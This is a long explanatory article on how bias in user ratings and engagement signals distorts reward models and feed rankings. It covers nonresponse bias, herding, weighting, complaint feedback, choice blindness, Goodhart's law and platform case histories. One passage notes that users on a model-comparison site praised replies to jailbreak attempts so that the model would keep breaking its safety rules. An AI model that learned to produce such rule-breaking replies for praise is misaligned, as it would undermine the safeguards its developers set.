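The error in the average of n ratings is the bias plus a chance part. The squared error is therefore bias² + 2 × bias × chance part + (chance part)². Over many samples, the chance part averages zero, so the middle term disappears. The last term averages variance/n, the square of the standard error, where the variance is that of a single rating. The mean squared error is thus bias² + variance/n.

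| Ratings | Standard error (points) | Root of the mean squared error (points) | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the true 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 45% to 65% | 83% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 50% to 60% | 48% |
| 1,600 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 53% to 57% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 54% to 56% | Almost none |

With 100 ratings, the random error is as large as the five-point bias, and the confidence interval is usually wide enough to include the true value. With 10,000 ratings, the interval extends only about one point on either side of an estimate that is still about five points off. Increasing the number of ratings from 10,000 to a million would lower the total error only from 5.02 points to 5.00.

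A random sample of 100 users would also have a typical error of 5 points, so the 10,000 biased ratings have an effective sample size of about 100.

### How little bias it takes

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much accuracy a sample loses when people's opinions affect whether they respond. Let R be 1 for users who rate and 0 for everyone else, let G be 1 for satisfied users and 0 for the rest, and let f be the share of users who rate. The share of satisfied users among the raters is the average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the share among all users leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). With σ for the standard deviation of G, this gives

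error = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This is plain algebra and holds for any sample, as long as people's ratings reflect their real opinions. A random sample of m users has a mean squared error of about σ²/m. Setting that equal to the square of the error above and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = f/(1 − f) × 1/r²

Survey data from the 2016 US presidential election suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between answering and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 voters picked at random. The 400 is the ratio of people who answer to people who don't (0.0101), divided by the square of the correlation (0.000025). This calculation uses the share of people who answer, not the number, so a million ratings from 1% of a chatbot's users would also be about as accurate as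 ratings from 400 randomly picked users at the same correlation.

A correlation of 0.005 between being satisfied and leaving a rating reflects a larger difference in behavior than it sounds. If half of all users are satisfied and 1% of users leave a rating, this correlation means that 1.05% of satisfied users rate, compared with 0.95% of dissatisfied users. Satisfied users are then about a tenth more likely to rate, which is plausible for any product. This inflates the estimated share of satisfied users by 2.5 percentage points, which equals the standard error of 400 random ratings.

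Coverage helps when it is nearly complete. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that people rightly trust a sample of 99% of the population, then wrongly trust samples that are merely big. If 99% of users rate, the missing 1% can change the result by at most one percentage point, but if only 80% rate, the missing 20% could change it by up to 20 points.

Developers can't calculate r from the ratings alone, because everyone in the data has rated. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when they learn the true result. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) does this for a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 election, whose respondents the survey company had matched to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. For estimating Trump's vote, the effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state. The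 4,222 respondents in Texas were only as informative as 19 randomly chosen ones, and the 88 in Wyoming as informative as 17. Using the average correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 estimates reduced their typical error from 13 points to 5, but this works only while the bias stays about the same. A developer could estimate r in a similar way by occasionally surveying a random sample of users and comparing their answers with the ordinary ratings.

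*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to a critique of large vaccination surveys, argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. It gives the example of deciding which areas need resources, where a large survey could still be as useful as thousands of random responses a week. A survey that is always 5 points too high will also measure a 3-point rise correctly.

In an A/B test, a bias shared by both versions cancels out, but the result can mislead when one version changes who rates. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with either version. With the old one, 2% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, so 75% of the ratings are positive. If the new version gets 3% of satisfied users to rate, the figure rises to 82%, though nobody is more satisfied. Meta's assistant may have gained some of its heart reactions this way when it began saying goodbye,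 since people often leave a heart as they close a chat.

### Where the bias comes from

People with strong opinions rate more often, since someone whose meal was just fine has little reason to review it. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) covers over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, the majority of reviews were at the positive end, with some at the negative end and few in between. The strength of this pattern varied with how selective a platform's customers were about what they reviewed. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) adds that ratings also skew positive because people mostly buy things they expect to like. Training a reward model on such ratings gives it few examples of the ordinary cases that make up most of real use.

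An item's position on the page affects how often it is clicked because users can't click on what they haven't seen. The chance of a click is the chance that the user looks at that position times the chance that they click once they have looked. Suppose 80% of users look at the top item and 10% click it, while 20% look at the fifth item and 4% click it. Among those who looked, 12.5% clicked the top item and 20% clicked the fifth, so the fifth is more attractive.

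Position can also affect choices among things that people have seen. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a classic experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason. The result may not carry over to search results, and the preferred side may differ on a screen. But anyone who shows annotators two replies side by side should randomise which one goes on the left, as Wu did.

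Earlier votes influence later ones. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested this on a news site similar to Reddit by giving randomly chosen comments an extra upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. Compared with leaving a comment untouched, an extra upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote it and raised its final score by 25% on average. Extra downvotes attracted some further downvotes but had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them with upvotes.

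Taylor adds in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that the planted votes drew more people to vote but didn't seem to draw a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions. The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. The 25% figure may therefore not carry over to another site.

Herding of this kind makes a count of votes less informative than it looks, because some later votes merely repeat the first. The obvious fix is to hide the score until a user has voted. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) cites research on a related design, in which hiding reviews until both parties had submitted theirs led to more reviews and less retaliation. Thumbs on a chat assistant's replies are normally private, so they avoid this bias. Conformity can sometimes help, however. Karaman (2021), in *Online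 Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, found that unprompted reviews would represent customers' experiences even less well without it, presumably because it pulls some extreme reviewers towards the middle.

The planted votes were also fake ratings, so the experiment roughly shows how much a manipulator could gain from one well-timed vote. Aral warned that marketers and political operatives could exploit the effect. Even if fakes don't influence later raters, they can change a new item's score substantially. An item with 7 positive ratings out of 10 has a score of 70%, and ten fake positive ratings raise it to 85%. After 1,000 honest ratings, the same ten fakes would raise it only to 70.3%. More data dilute a fixed number of fakes, but not a steady supply. If the seller buys one fake for every ten honest ratings, the score will stay at about 73% however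 many ratings come in. A group that pressed thumbs-down on every reply criticising a certain politician could similarly teach a reward model a preference that most users don't share.

### Weighting the ratings

An assistant's heavy users may be both happier and much more willing to rate than its other users. If developers know how likely each kind of user is to rate, they can correct for this difference by inverse propensity weighting, which weights each rating by 1 divided by the probability that such a user would leave one. If one user in fifty in a group leaves a rating, each rating from that group counts as fifty ratings.

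| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Satisfied | 50% | 90% |
| Probability of rating | 2% | 20% |
| Ratings | 160 | 400 |
| Positive ratings | 80 | 360 |
| Weight of each rating | 50 | 5 |

Overall, 5,800 of the 10,000 users are satisfied, or 58%. The plain average of the ratings is 440/560, or 79%. The weighted average is

(80 × 50 + 360 × 5)/(160 × 50 + 400 × 5) = 5,800/10,000 = 58%

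Weighting increases the chance error, because the result now depends mostly on 160 ratings from light users. Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size of weighted data is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This gives 10,000²/410,000, or about 244, so the 560 weighted ratings are only about as precise as 244 unweighted ones. The standard error rises from 1.7 points to 3.2. That increase is worth accepting to remove a bias of 21 points, but not a bias of 1 point.

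Weighting adds more variance when fewer users leave ratings. If one user in a thousand in some group leaves a rating, each of those ratings gets a weight of 1,000, and one person's bad mood can change the result. Developers often cap the weights, which reduces variance but brings back some bias. If nobody in a group ever rates, weighting can't correct for the missing ratings.

Weighting also corrects only for differences that the developers can see. Suppose satisfied light users are twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, though 2% of light users still rate overall. About 107 of their 160 ratings would then be positive, and the weighted average would be 71% instead of 58%. Kish's effective sample size would still be 244, because it depends only on the weights. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Kish's measure covers the variance that weighting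 adds but leaves out any remaining selection bias, which Meng's version includes. Matching on visible traits didn't remove the bias from the election survey either, because Trump supporters were less likely to answer than other people of the same gender and race.

### Randomising what users see and who is asked

To weight clicks by position, developers need to know how often users look at each position. They can find out by showing the same items in randomly chosen positions. If a set of items gets clicks from 8% of users at the top and 2% in fifth place, only position can explain the difference, apart from chance. Users are then about a quarter as likely to look at fifth place as at the top, so each click there should count four times as much. The experiment needs only a small share of traffic, though the users in it get a worse-ordered page.

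A system that already picks items at random, as Thompson sampling does, can record the probability of showing each one. The weights can then use known probabilities instead of estimates, which removes one source of error.

Instead of waiting for volunteers, a developer can also ask one in a hundred users, chosen at random, whether the last reply helped. Karaman found that requests for reviews brought in people with moderate experiences in particular, which made the spread of ratings more representative. But requested and unprompted reviews overstated the average experience equally, compared with customers' private ratings. Asking for reviews on a company's own website also reduced the number of one-star reviews on an outside platform.

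Choosing at random which users to ask doesn't ensure that they will answer. If 30% of the users asked reply and 70% of those are satisfied, the satisfied share of everyone asked could be anywhere from 21%, if all the others are dissatisfied, to 91%, if all the others are satisfied. Few developers would take the ends of that range seriously, but the margin of error usually reported with a survey result doesn't account for nonresponse at all. Chooi cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski in which allowing for the unknown views of people who didn't respond raised a poll's margin from about 3% to about 49%.

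Encouraging some users more strongly to respond gives some evidence about how nonrespondents would have answered. A developer could send a reminder to a randomly chosen half of the sample. If the reminder raises the response rate from 30% to 50% and the share of satisfied respondents stays at 70%, reluctant users probably resemble willing ones. If that share falls to 62%, only 50% of the extra respondents were satisfied, and the users who still haven't answered may be no happier.

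### Complaints in the text of chats

Chat users often praise or criticise a reply in their next message without being asked. Researchers disagree about whether this feedback is too noisy to train on or whether the usual tests fail to detect its value.

Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements for each reply that users had complained about, one using the complaint and one from the original request alone. In one of their two chat datasets, a reward model scored the complaint-based reply higher in 48% of comparisons when given both the request and the complaint, but in only 19% when given the request alone. Training on the complaint-based replies mostly helped on short questions, but on long, difficult ones it led to lower scores in all four comparisons than training on fresh replies to randomly chosen requests.

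In the data collected from a site where people compare models, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded all praised replies would reward some of the worst ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the fault lies in the judging. They took good replies to difficult questions and had a model put one mistake into each. In one reply, an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database became an instruction to delete all accounts. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the replies, with and without a simulated user's comment on the mistake. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints. A judge model that knew the complaint checked whether each new reply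 had dealt with it.

| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted mistakes, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

They then asked a judge model to compare the two new replies without seeing the complaint. When only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge should always have preferred it. For real complaints, it did so in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% is not necessarily worse than guessing. The replies written without feedback tended to contain more style changes, which the judge seemed to favor. If a judge misses the same kind of improvement every time, testing on more questions won't reveal the error.

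That is good evidence that complaints contain information a model can use, at least where the mistakes were planted and the right answer was known. The evidence from real complaints is weaker. Human checkers agreed poorly with the judge about which real complaints a reply had addressed, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for planted mistakes. The team had also filtered out about half of the real feedback because it reflected one person's wishes, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it had to be vegan.

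The explanation fits some of Liu's results better than others. A judge that sees only the request can easily miss what the user wanted, which may account for the 19%. The 48% is harder to explain this way, because the reward model was given the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so they haven't shown that learning from complaints improves answers to new questions. Settling this would require training one model with complaints and one without, then having users try both on their own tasks without knowing which is which.

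### How firmly people hold their preferences

All these corrections assume that a rater has an opinion to report. Wu tested this assumption with a choice blindness experiment, in which people choose an option and the researcher secretly swaps it for the one they rejected. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and explained some of their choices on the next page. In four cases per person, that page showed the rejected reply as the one they had selected.

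The participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in a reply with the claim that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

People may have had a preference in some of the nine in ten swaps they did not object to. In 34.5% of all swaps, they raised no objection but gave an explanation that matched the reply they had really chosen. In another 21% the explanation matched the swapped reply, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). Some people may also have noticed the swap but not bothered to mention it in a paid online task. The experiment tests whether people notice and report a swap. Showing them the same pair a week later would test more directly whether they would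 choose the same reply again, but Wu leaves that for later work.

For training, it matters whether unstable choices are random. If people prefer reply A to reply B 73% of the time and a random tenth of the labels are reversed, the recorded figure becomes 68%, and enough labels will still show that A is preferred. But if unsure raters tend to pick the longer reply, or the one shown on the right, more labels will strengthen that bias in the reward model.

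Wu also trained reward models on a public preference dataset after reversing some of the labels. Reversing a random 30% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 4.5 points, so a developer watching accuracy might not notice, but it changed which reply the model preferred in 20% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two replies were closest in quality changed the preference in 40%. Wu's procedure is harsher than real indecision because it made all of those close labels wrong, whereas a rater with no firm view would still pick the better reply about half the time.

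## Why the most engaging option may not be the most beneficial

Even if a developer could remove all of these errors and predict exactly how long each user would watch each video, showing people the videos they would watch longest could still leave them worse off. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

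### Where the correlation breaks

For a reward signal, the law means that a proxy can correlate with benefit across ordinary items but fail to predict it among the items that score highest on the proxy. In this invented example, viewers rate how much each video was worth to them, out of 10, a week after watching it.

| Video | Average minutes watched | Worth to viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Blurry concert clip | 1 | 1 |
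| Reposted joke | 2 | 2 |
| Weather forecast | 3 | 4 |
| Recipe | 4 | 5 |
| Bicycle repair guide | 5 | 7 |
| Interview with a historian | 6 | 8 |
| Repair guide padded with repeats | 7 | 6 |
| Celebrity feud with a cliffhanger | 8 | 3 |

Across all eight videos, the correlation between watch time and worth is 0.57, so watch time is a fair way to weed out the worst ones. Among the three most-watched videos, the correlation is −0.99. A system that always shows the most-watched video would show the celebrity feud, which is worth 3, while a random pick would be worth 4.5 on average.

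In extremal Goodhart, strong selection for engagement reaches items unlike those for which engagement correlated with benefit. This problem may not appear under weak selection, so it is harder to anticipate than the winner's curse, where a high score is partly luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, calls the winner's curse regressional Goodhart and notes that a Bayesian estimate can correct it.

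El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as benefit plus a discrepancy and ask what happens among the top scorers. If both follow bell curves, the correlation among the top scorers fades very slowly. If benefit has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, benefit stops rising at some point while the score continues to climb. If very large discrepancies are more common than very large benefits, the correlation among the top scorers can turn negative. As a rough rule for such cases, they suggest not selecting a smaller share of items than

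√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation across all items. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about half the items, and with 0.99 it is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows ten posts out of a thousand is already that selective.

A fading correlation does no harm by itself, as Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, point out. When benefit and discrepancy follow a joint bell curve, the average benefit of items scoring above a high threshold m is roughly

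m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of benefit, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. When c is zero, the fraction is the same shrinkage factor as for the highest-scored reply. Under a joint bell curve, a proxy that correlates positively with benefit overall therefore never does harm among the highest-scored items. It can do harm only if the relation changes there, for instance because the largest discrepancies fall on items with little benefit. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which benefit falls to its minimum as the score rises. Whether engagement behaves this way depends on what makes the most engaging items engaging.

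### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have more safely assumed that the guest wanted more.

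They model a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if it likes the item, the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account how the impulsive self will behave. Kleinberg and colleagues judge utility, the economist's term for how well off someone is, by the deliberate self's standards. Four quantities describe a feed and its user:

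| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | Moreishness | Chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self |
| q | Span | Chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more |
| v | Value | Average worth of an item while the deliberate self wants more |
| W | Outside option | Worth of what the user could be doing instead, per item |

A visit begins with the items that the deliberate self wants. If their expected number is L, then L = 1 + qL, because there is always one item and, with probability q, the process starts afresh. So L = 1/(1 − q), and each of these items leaves the user better off by v − W. Once the deliberate self has had enough, the user remains for as long as item after item appeals to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Hence

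engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Engagement here is the expected number of items per visit. If the expression for utility is negative, the user stays away, and engagement and utility are both zero.

Suppose two video feeds both have W = 1, q = 0.8 and v = 3, but differ in p. The user's deliberate self wants to watch five items on average, for a utility of 10. With p = 0.2, the user also watches an average of 0.25 unwanted items, so engagement is 5.25 and utility is 9.75. With p = 0.9, the user watches an average of nine unwanted items, so engagement rises to 14 and utility falls to 1. An A/B test that measured session length would favour the feed with p = 0.9.

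| Moreishness | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 9.75 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement peaks exactly where the user's utility reaches zero. If a platform made its feed steadily harder to put down, a user's sessions would grow longer until the user abruptly quit. Real users have different alternatives and would quit at different points, so the platform would see longer sessions from fewer people. The researchers therefore recommend counting how many users come back as well as how long they stay.

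Session length alone can't show which kind of feed a platform has. A feed with p = 0, q = 13/14 and v = 3 also averages 14 items per visit, but its utility is 28.

Removing everything moreish can also reduce benefit, because what makes an item hard to leave may also make it more enjoyable, as a lively presenter can in a science video. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, while q and W stay the same. Setting the derivative of utility to zero gives the best moreishness, p = 1 − √0.2 ≈ 0.55. Utility rises from 10 at p = 0 to 11.5 at that point, then falls to zero at p = 0.94. Engagement rises over the whole range, from 5 items to 19.7, so it is a good guide to utility only up to p ≈ 0.55.

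The model assumes that users can judge how good a visit will be, so utility never falls below zero. Someone who underestimates the pull of a feed could keep opening it even though the visits leave them worse off. The model also leaves out habits that form over time, so it may understate the damage from a very moreish feed.

### Content that takes longer than it needs to

Engagement can mislead even when the impulsive self has no influence. Suppose a user wants to fix a bicycle, with W = 1 and p = 0. A concise series of clips has q = 0.5 and v = 5, so she watches two clips and ends up 8 units better off. A padded series has q = 0.9 and v = 1.5, so she needs ten clips and gains only half a unit from each, for a total of 5. She never watches a clip against her better judgement, because each one brings her closer to a working bicycle. A chat assistant that spreads the answer to a tax question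 over ten messages would have the same effect.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can leave the user worse off than the best content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value. If it is no more moreish, its longer visits must come from a longer span. The user then gets more good items without any more unwanted ones, so they can be worse off only if each item is worth less.

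Engagement is therefore a good target when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues also bound the loss from optimizing for engagement. If p is never above 0.05, all values lie within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed averages five items per visit, then the most engaging feed reduces utility by at most about 1.2 units out of roughly 10. These conditions might hold within a narrow category, such as complete recordings of concerts, but they are unlikely to hold across a whole video platform.

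### How creators respond

So far the platform has chosen among fixed items, but creators also notice what gets shown and adapt. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can raise engagement with quality or with gaming, meaning tricks such as clickbait headlines and inflammatory language. In their simplest version,

engagement = quality + gaming

user's utility = quality − gaming/t + a

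creator's cost = quality + c × gaming

Here t is the user's tolerance for gaming, and a is the user's utility from an item with neither quality nor gaming. The cost c is below 1, so a creator can raise engagement more easily by gaming than by improving quality. The user accepts any item with a utility of at least zero, and the platform shows the most engaging of these. The creator gains 1 if its item is shown.

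Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing only their own strategy. With t = 1 and a = 1, a creator can add one unit of gaming before any user leaves. Each further unit drives users away unless the creator also adds a unit of quality. In equilibrium, items with more gaming therefore also have higher quality.

Immorlica and colleagues tested this theory on a survey in which 1,730 people judged tweets from their own feeds. Tweets with angrier authors had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. The test uses anger as a measure of gaming and likes as a measure of quality. But anger may itself attract likes, so the survey gives the theory only weak support.

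The table shows what a creator who spends 0.9 would make in this example.

| Platform ranks by | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, with free gaming (c = 0) | 0.90 | 1.90 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Engagement, with costly gaming (c = 0.5) | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.53 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.90 |

Making gaming harder lowers quality, because creators still have to game to win and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula may improve what users see, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. But higher quality doesn't make these users better off, because creators use it to get users to tolerate more gaming. Users in this example are even slightly worse off on average when gaming takes no effort, because every creator then adds as much of it as users will tolerate,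 including creators who put in little effort overall.

If the platform picked items at random, creators would have no reason to invest anything, and each user would get a utility of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are all alike and a is positive, ranking by engagement always leaves them worse off than random picks. If a is zero or negative, users get no utility either way.

Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. When users' tolerance varies widely, each creator targets one small group, so they have little to win and invest little in quality. If the platform ranks by quality instead, the best item can win every user, so creators compete harder. Platforms can't observe quality directly, so they could only approximate this, for example with occasional ratings.

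Engagement ranking does better in some versions of the model. If users are all alike, it produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking, and if gaming also takes creators no effort, users see content of the same quality under both. With two kinds of user, engagement ranking can leave users better off on average than random picks if the two kinds are similar enough. This is probably because creators limit gaming to keep the less tolerant users, so the more tolerant ones benefit. If the two kinds differ enough, creators can target each separately, and random picks can again be better for users on average.

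The model assumes that users can tell what an item is worth before they consume it. Readers often discover that a headline was clickbait only after clicking, so real creators may be able to use more clickbait than the model predicts.

### Popular and niche items

Engagement can mislead even when users always choose what is best for them and creators don't try to game the system. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models this case. Engagement misleads in the model because a choice counts as 1 whether the user mildly likes an item or loves it.

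On each visit, the platform offers two items, and the user picks one or neither. A popular item is worth 1 to everyone. A niche item is worth −1 to most users, but a share s of them love it and value it at (1 − s)/s, so that its average worth is zero. Some random variation in taste is added to each option. If the two items are worth V₁ and V₂, the chance that the user picks either is

(e^V₁ + e^V₂)/(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

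With two popular items this is 84%. For a user who dislikes niche items, replacing one popular item with a niche one lowers it to 76%. When s is small enough, the platform therefore gets the most engagement by showing everyone only popular items, and it never finds out who would have loved the niche ones.

Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one popular and one niche item. After each choice, the platform updates its estimated probability that the user loves niche items, and it switches to two popular items once that probability falls below its starting value. A user who dislikes niche items picks one by chance only 9% of the time, so for most users the experiment ends after one visit. The table compares this policy with showing only popular items when s is close to zero.

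| Weight of each visit relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

The platform gives up little by exploring because it uses only one of its two places to do so and soon stops if the user isn't interested. This is an advantage over testing an uncertain item on its own.

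The gain in utility is less impressive because it all goes to a few users, who must value niche items extremely highly. If one user in 500 loves niche items, each niche item is worth 499 to that user, compared with 1 for a popular item. Average utility rises by about half, but the other 499 users gain nothing and lose a little on their first visit. Few videos are worth 499 times as much as a popular one to anyone, although one that leads to a new career might be.

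A platform that gives heavy weight to future engagement would also discover many niche tastes by pursuing engagement alone. Users who love niche items almost always pick one when it is available, so identifying these users raises engagement on every later visit. At a weight of 0.99, the formulas imply that starting with a mixture raises engagement if more than about 0.6% of users love niche items. A real ranking system may still miss these users if it optimizes only for the next click.

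Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme tastes, without assuming that the platform knows how common each taste is. A simpler policy showed one item of each type for a fixed number of visits, then only the type that the user had picked more often. If few users liked niche items and the platform weighted later visits heavily, utility again rose substantially with very little loss of engagement.

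### The case for engagement

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Choices can show things that surveys miss. Someone may say in a survey that she wants more documentaries because she feels she ought to, yet watch comedies and be glad she did. A survey of a few hundred people could easily miss the one user in 500 who loves a niche subject, but her click on one well-chosen recommendation would reveal her interest.

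*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings made users substantially better off than showing everyone the same bestseller list, though the gains were uneven. The team measured the gains as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay. Researchers usually estimate that worth from people's choices, so the result is stronger evidence for personalisation than for the assumption that choices reflect benefit.

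In the two-selves model, longer visits always mean higher utility when p is zero and every item has the same value, which supports revealed preference. In the bicycle example, p is also zero, but longer visits mean lower utility because padding has reduced the value of each clip.

Engagement data are also abundant. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce far less data. But even with unlimited data on session length, a platform would still prefer the feed with p = 0.9. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that behavioural signals mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially where people respond to many items. The most plentiful data may therefore be most informative about the impulsive self.

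Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small survey to find where engagement can be trusted, then relying on the larger set of engagement data in those cases. The platform asks users after a visit how worthwhile it was and compares their answers with the visit's length. In the feed with p = 0.2, longer visits are always better on average. In the feed with p = 0.9, average utility rises until a visit reaches about nine items, then falls, and visits of 22 items or more leave the user worse off. The platform can also look at how users respond to suggested breaks. If many leave as soon as the app suggests one, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there.

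The objection about paternalism is harder to settle. A tired nurse who watches silly videos after a shift may be doing exactly what she wants, and a designer who replaced them with lectures would be imposing his own taste. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's deliberate preferences are the ones to serve. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models choice as a weighted mixture of enrichment and temptation, and defines enrichment as whatever the user genuinely wants to optimise. This definition leaves the goal to the user, but the designer still has to find out what it is.

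The models don't support treating long visits as harmful in themselves. Even the user of the feed with p = 0.9 is one unit of utility better off than she would be if it were banned. Reducing the feed's moreishness to 0.2 would give her almost nine more units, as judged by the self that chose to open the app.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows that following engagement also puts a burden on users. In its example, someone wants calm music while working, but a favourite singer's songs keep her listening longer. Suppose the singer's songs hold her for 60 minutes once she starts, and calm music for 20. A service that maximises listening time will choose calm music only if she accepts the singer's songs less than a third of the time, because 60 × 1/3 = 20. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now, so refusing is worthwhile only if she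 gives enough weight to later recommendations. Shirali proves that users who look far enough ahead can steer the service, while the rest end up with whatever maximises engagement.

The same conflict arises when an engineer wants a quick answer from a chatbot whose developers profit from long conversations. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that has no other benefit to the user, can greatly reduce the foresight she needs. The button leaves the judgement to the user, but it helps only if she notices that she is getting the wrong thing and the developers count her click against that output.

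## What feeds and video platforms found

YouTube and Facebook have each changed what their ranking systems optimize for several times, usually because the old target rewarded content the companies didn't want or no longer kept people active. Company posts and leaked documents explain many of these changes. Independent researchers have measured what the resulting feeds show people and how people respond.

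### Changes of target at YouTube and Facebook

Until March 2012, YouTube recommended videos according to how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares this to suggesting a television show because many people briefly landed on it while changing channels. The company added that titles and thumbnails don't always show what a video contains. In another post that year, YouTube acknowledged that the old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, for example by showing cleavage in their thumbnails.

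The new system favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, including whatever the viewer watched next. Some creators were already shortening their videos so that viewers would finish more of them, while others were making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that this might not help, since neither change necessarily lengthened the visit.

Total viewing time rose immediately, which YouTube took as a sign that viewers were happier. But viewing time also rises when a feed is harder to leave, as in the two-selves model. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow later wrote that "not all watchtime is equal", and that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The company didn't want viewers to regret the time they spent watching, so it began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It uses the answers to measure "valued watchtime",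 the time people spend on videos they consider valuable.

Falling engagement led to Facebook's best-known change, according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. In December 2017 the company planned a metric called "meaningful social interactions", which it introduced early in 2018. The metric gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and factored in the relationship between the people involved. To help set the weights, Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, KEYT reports. Respondents cared more about who the other person was than about the type of interaction.

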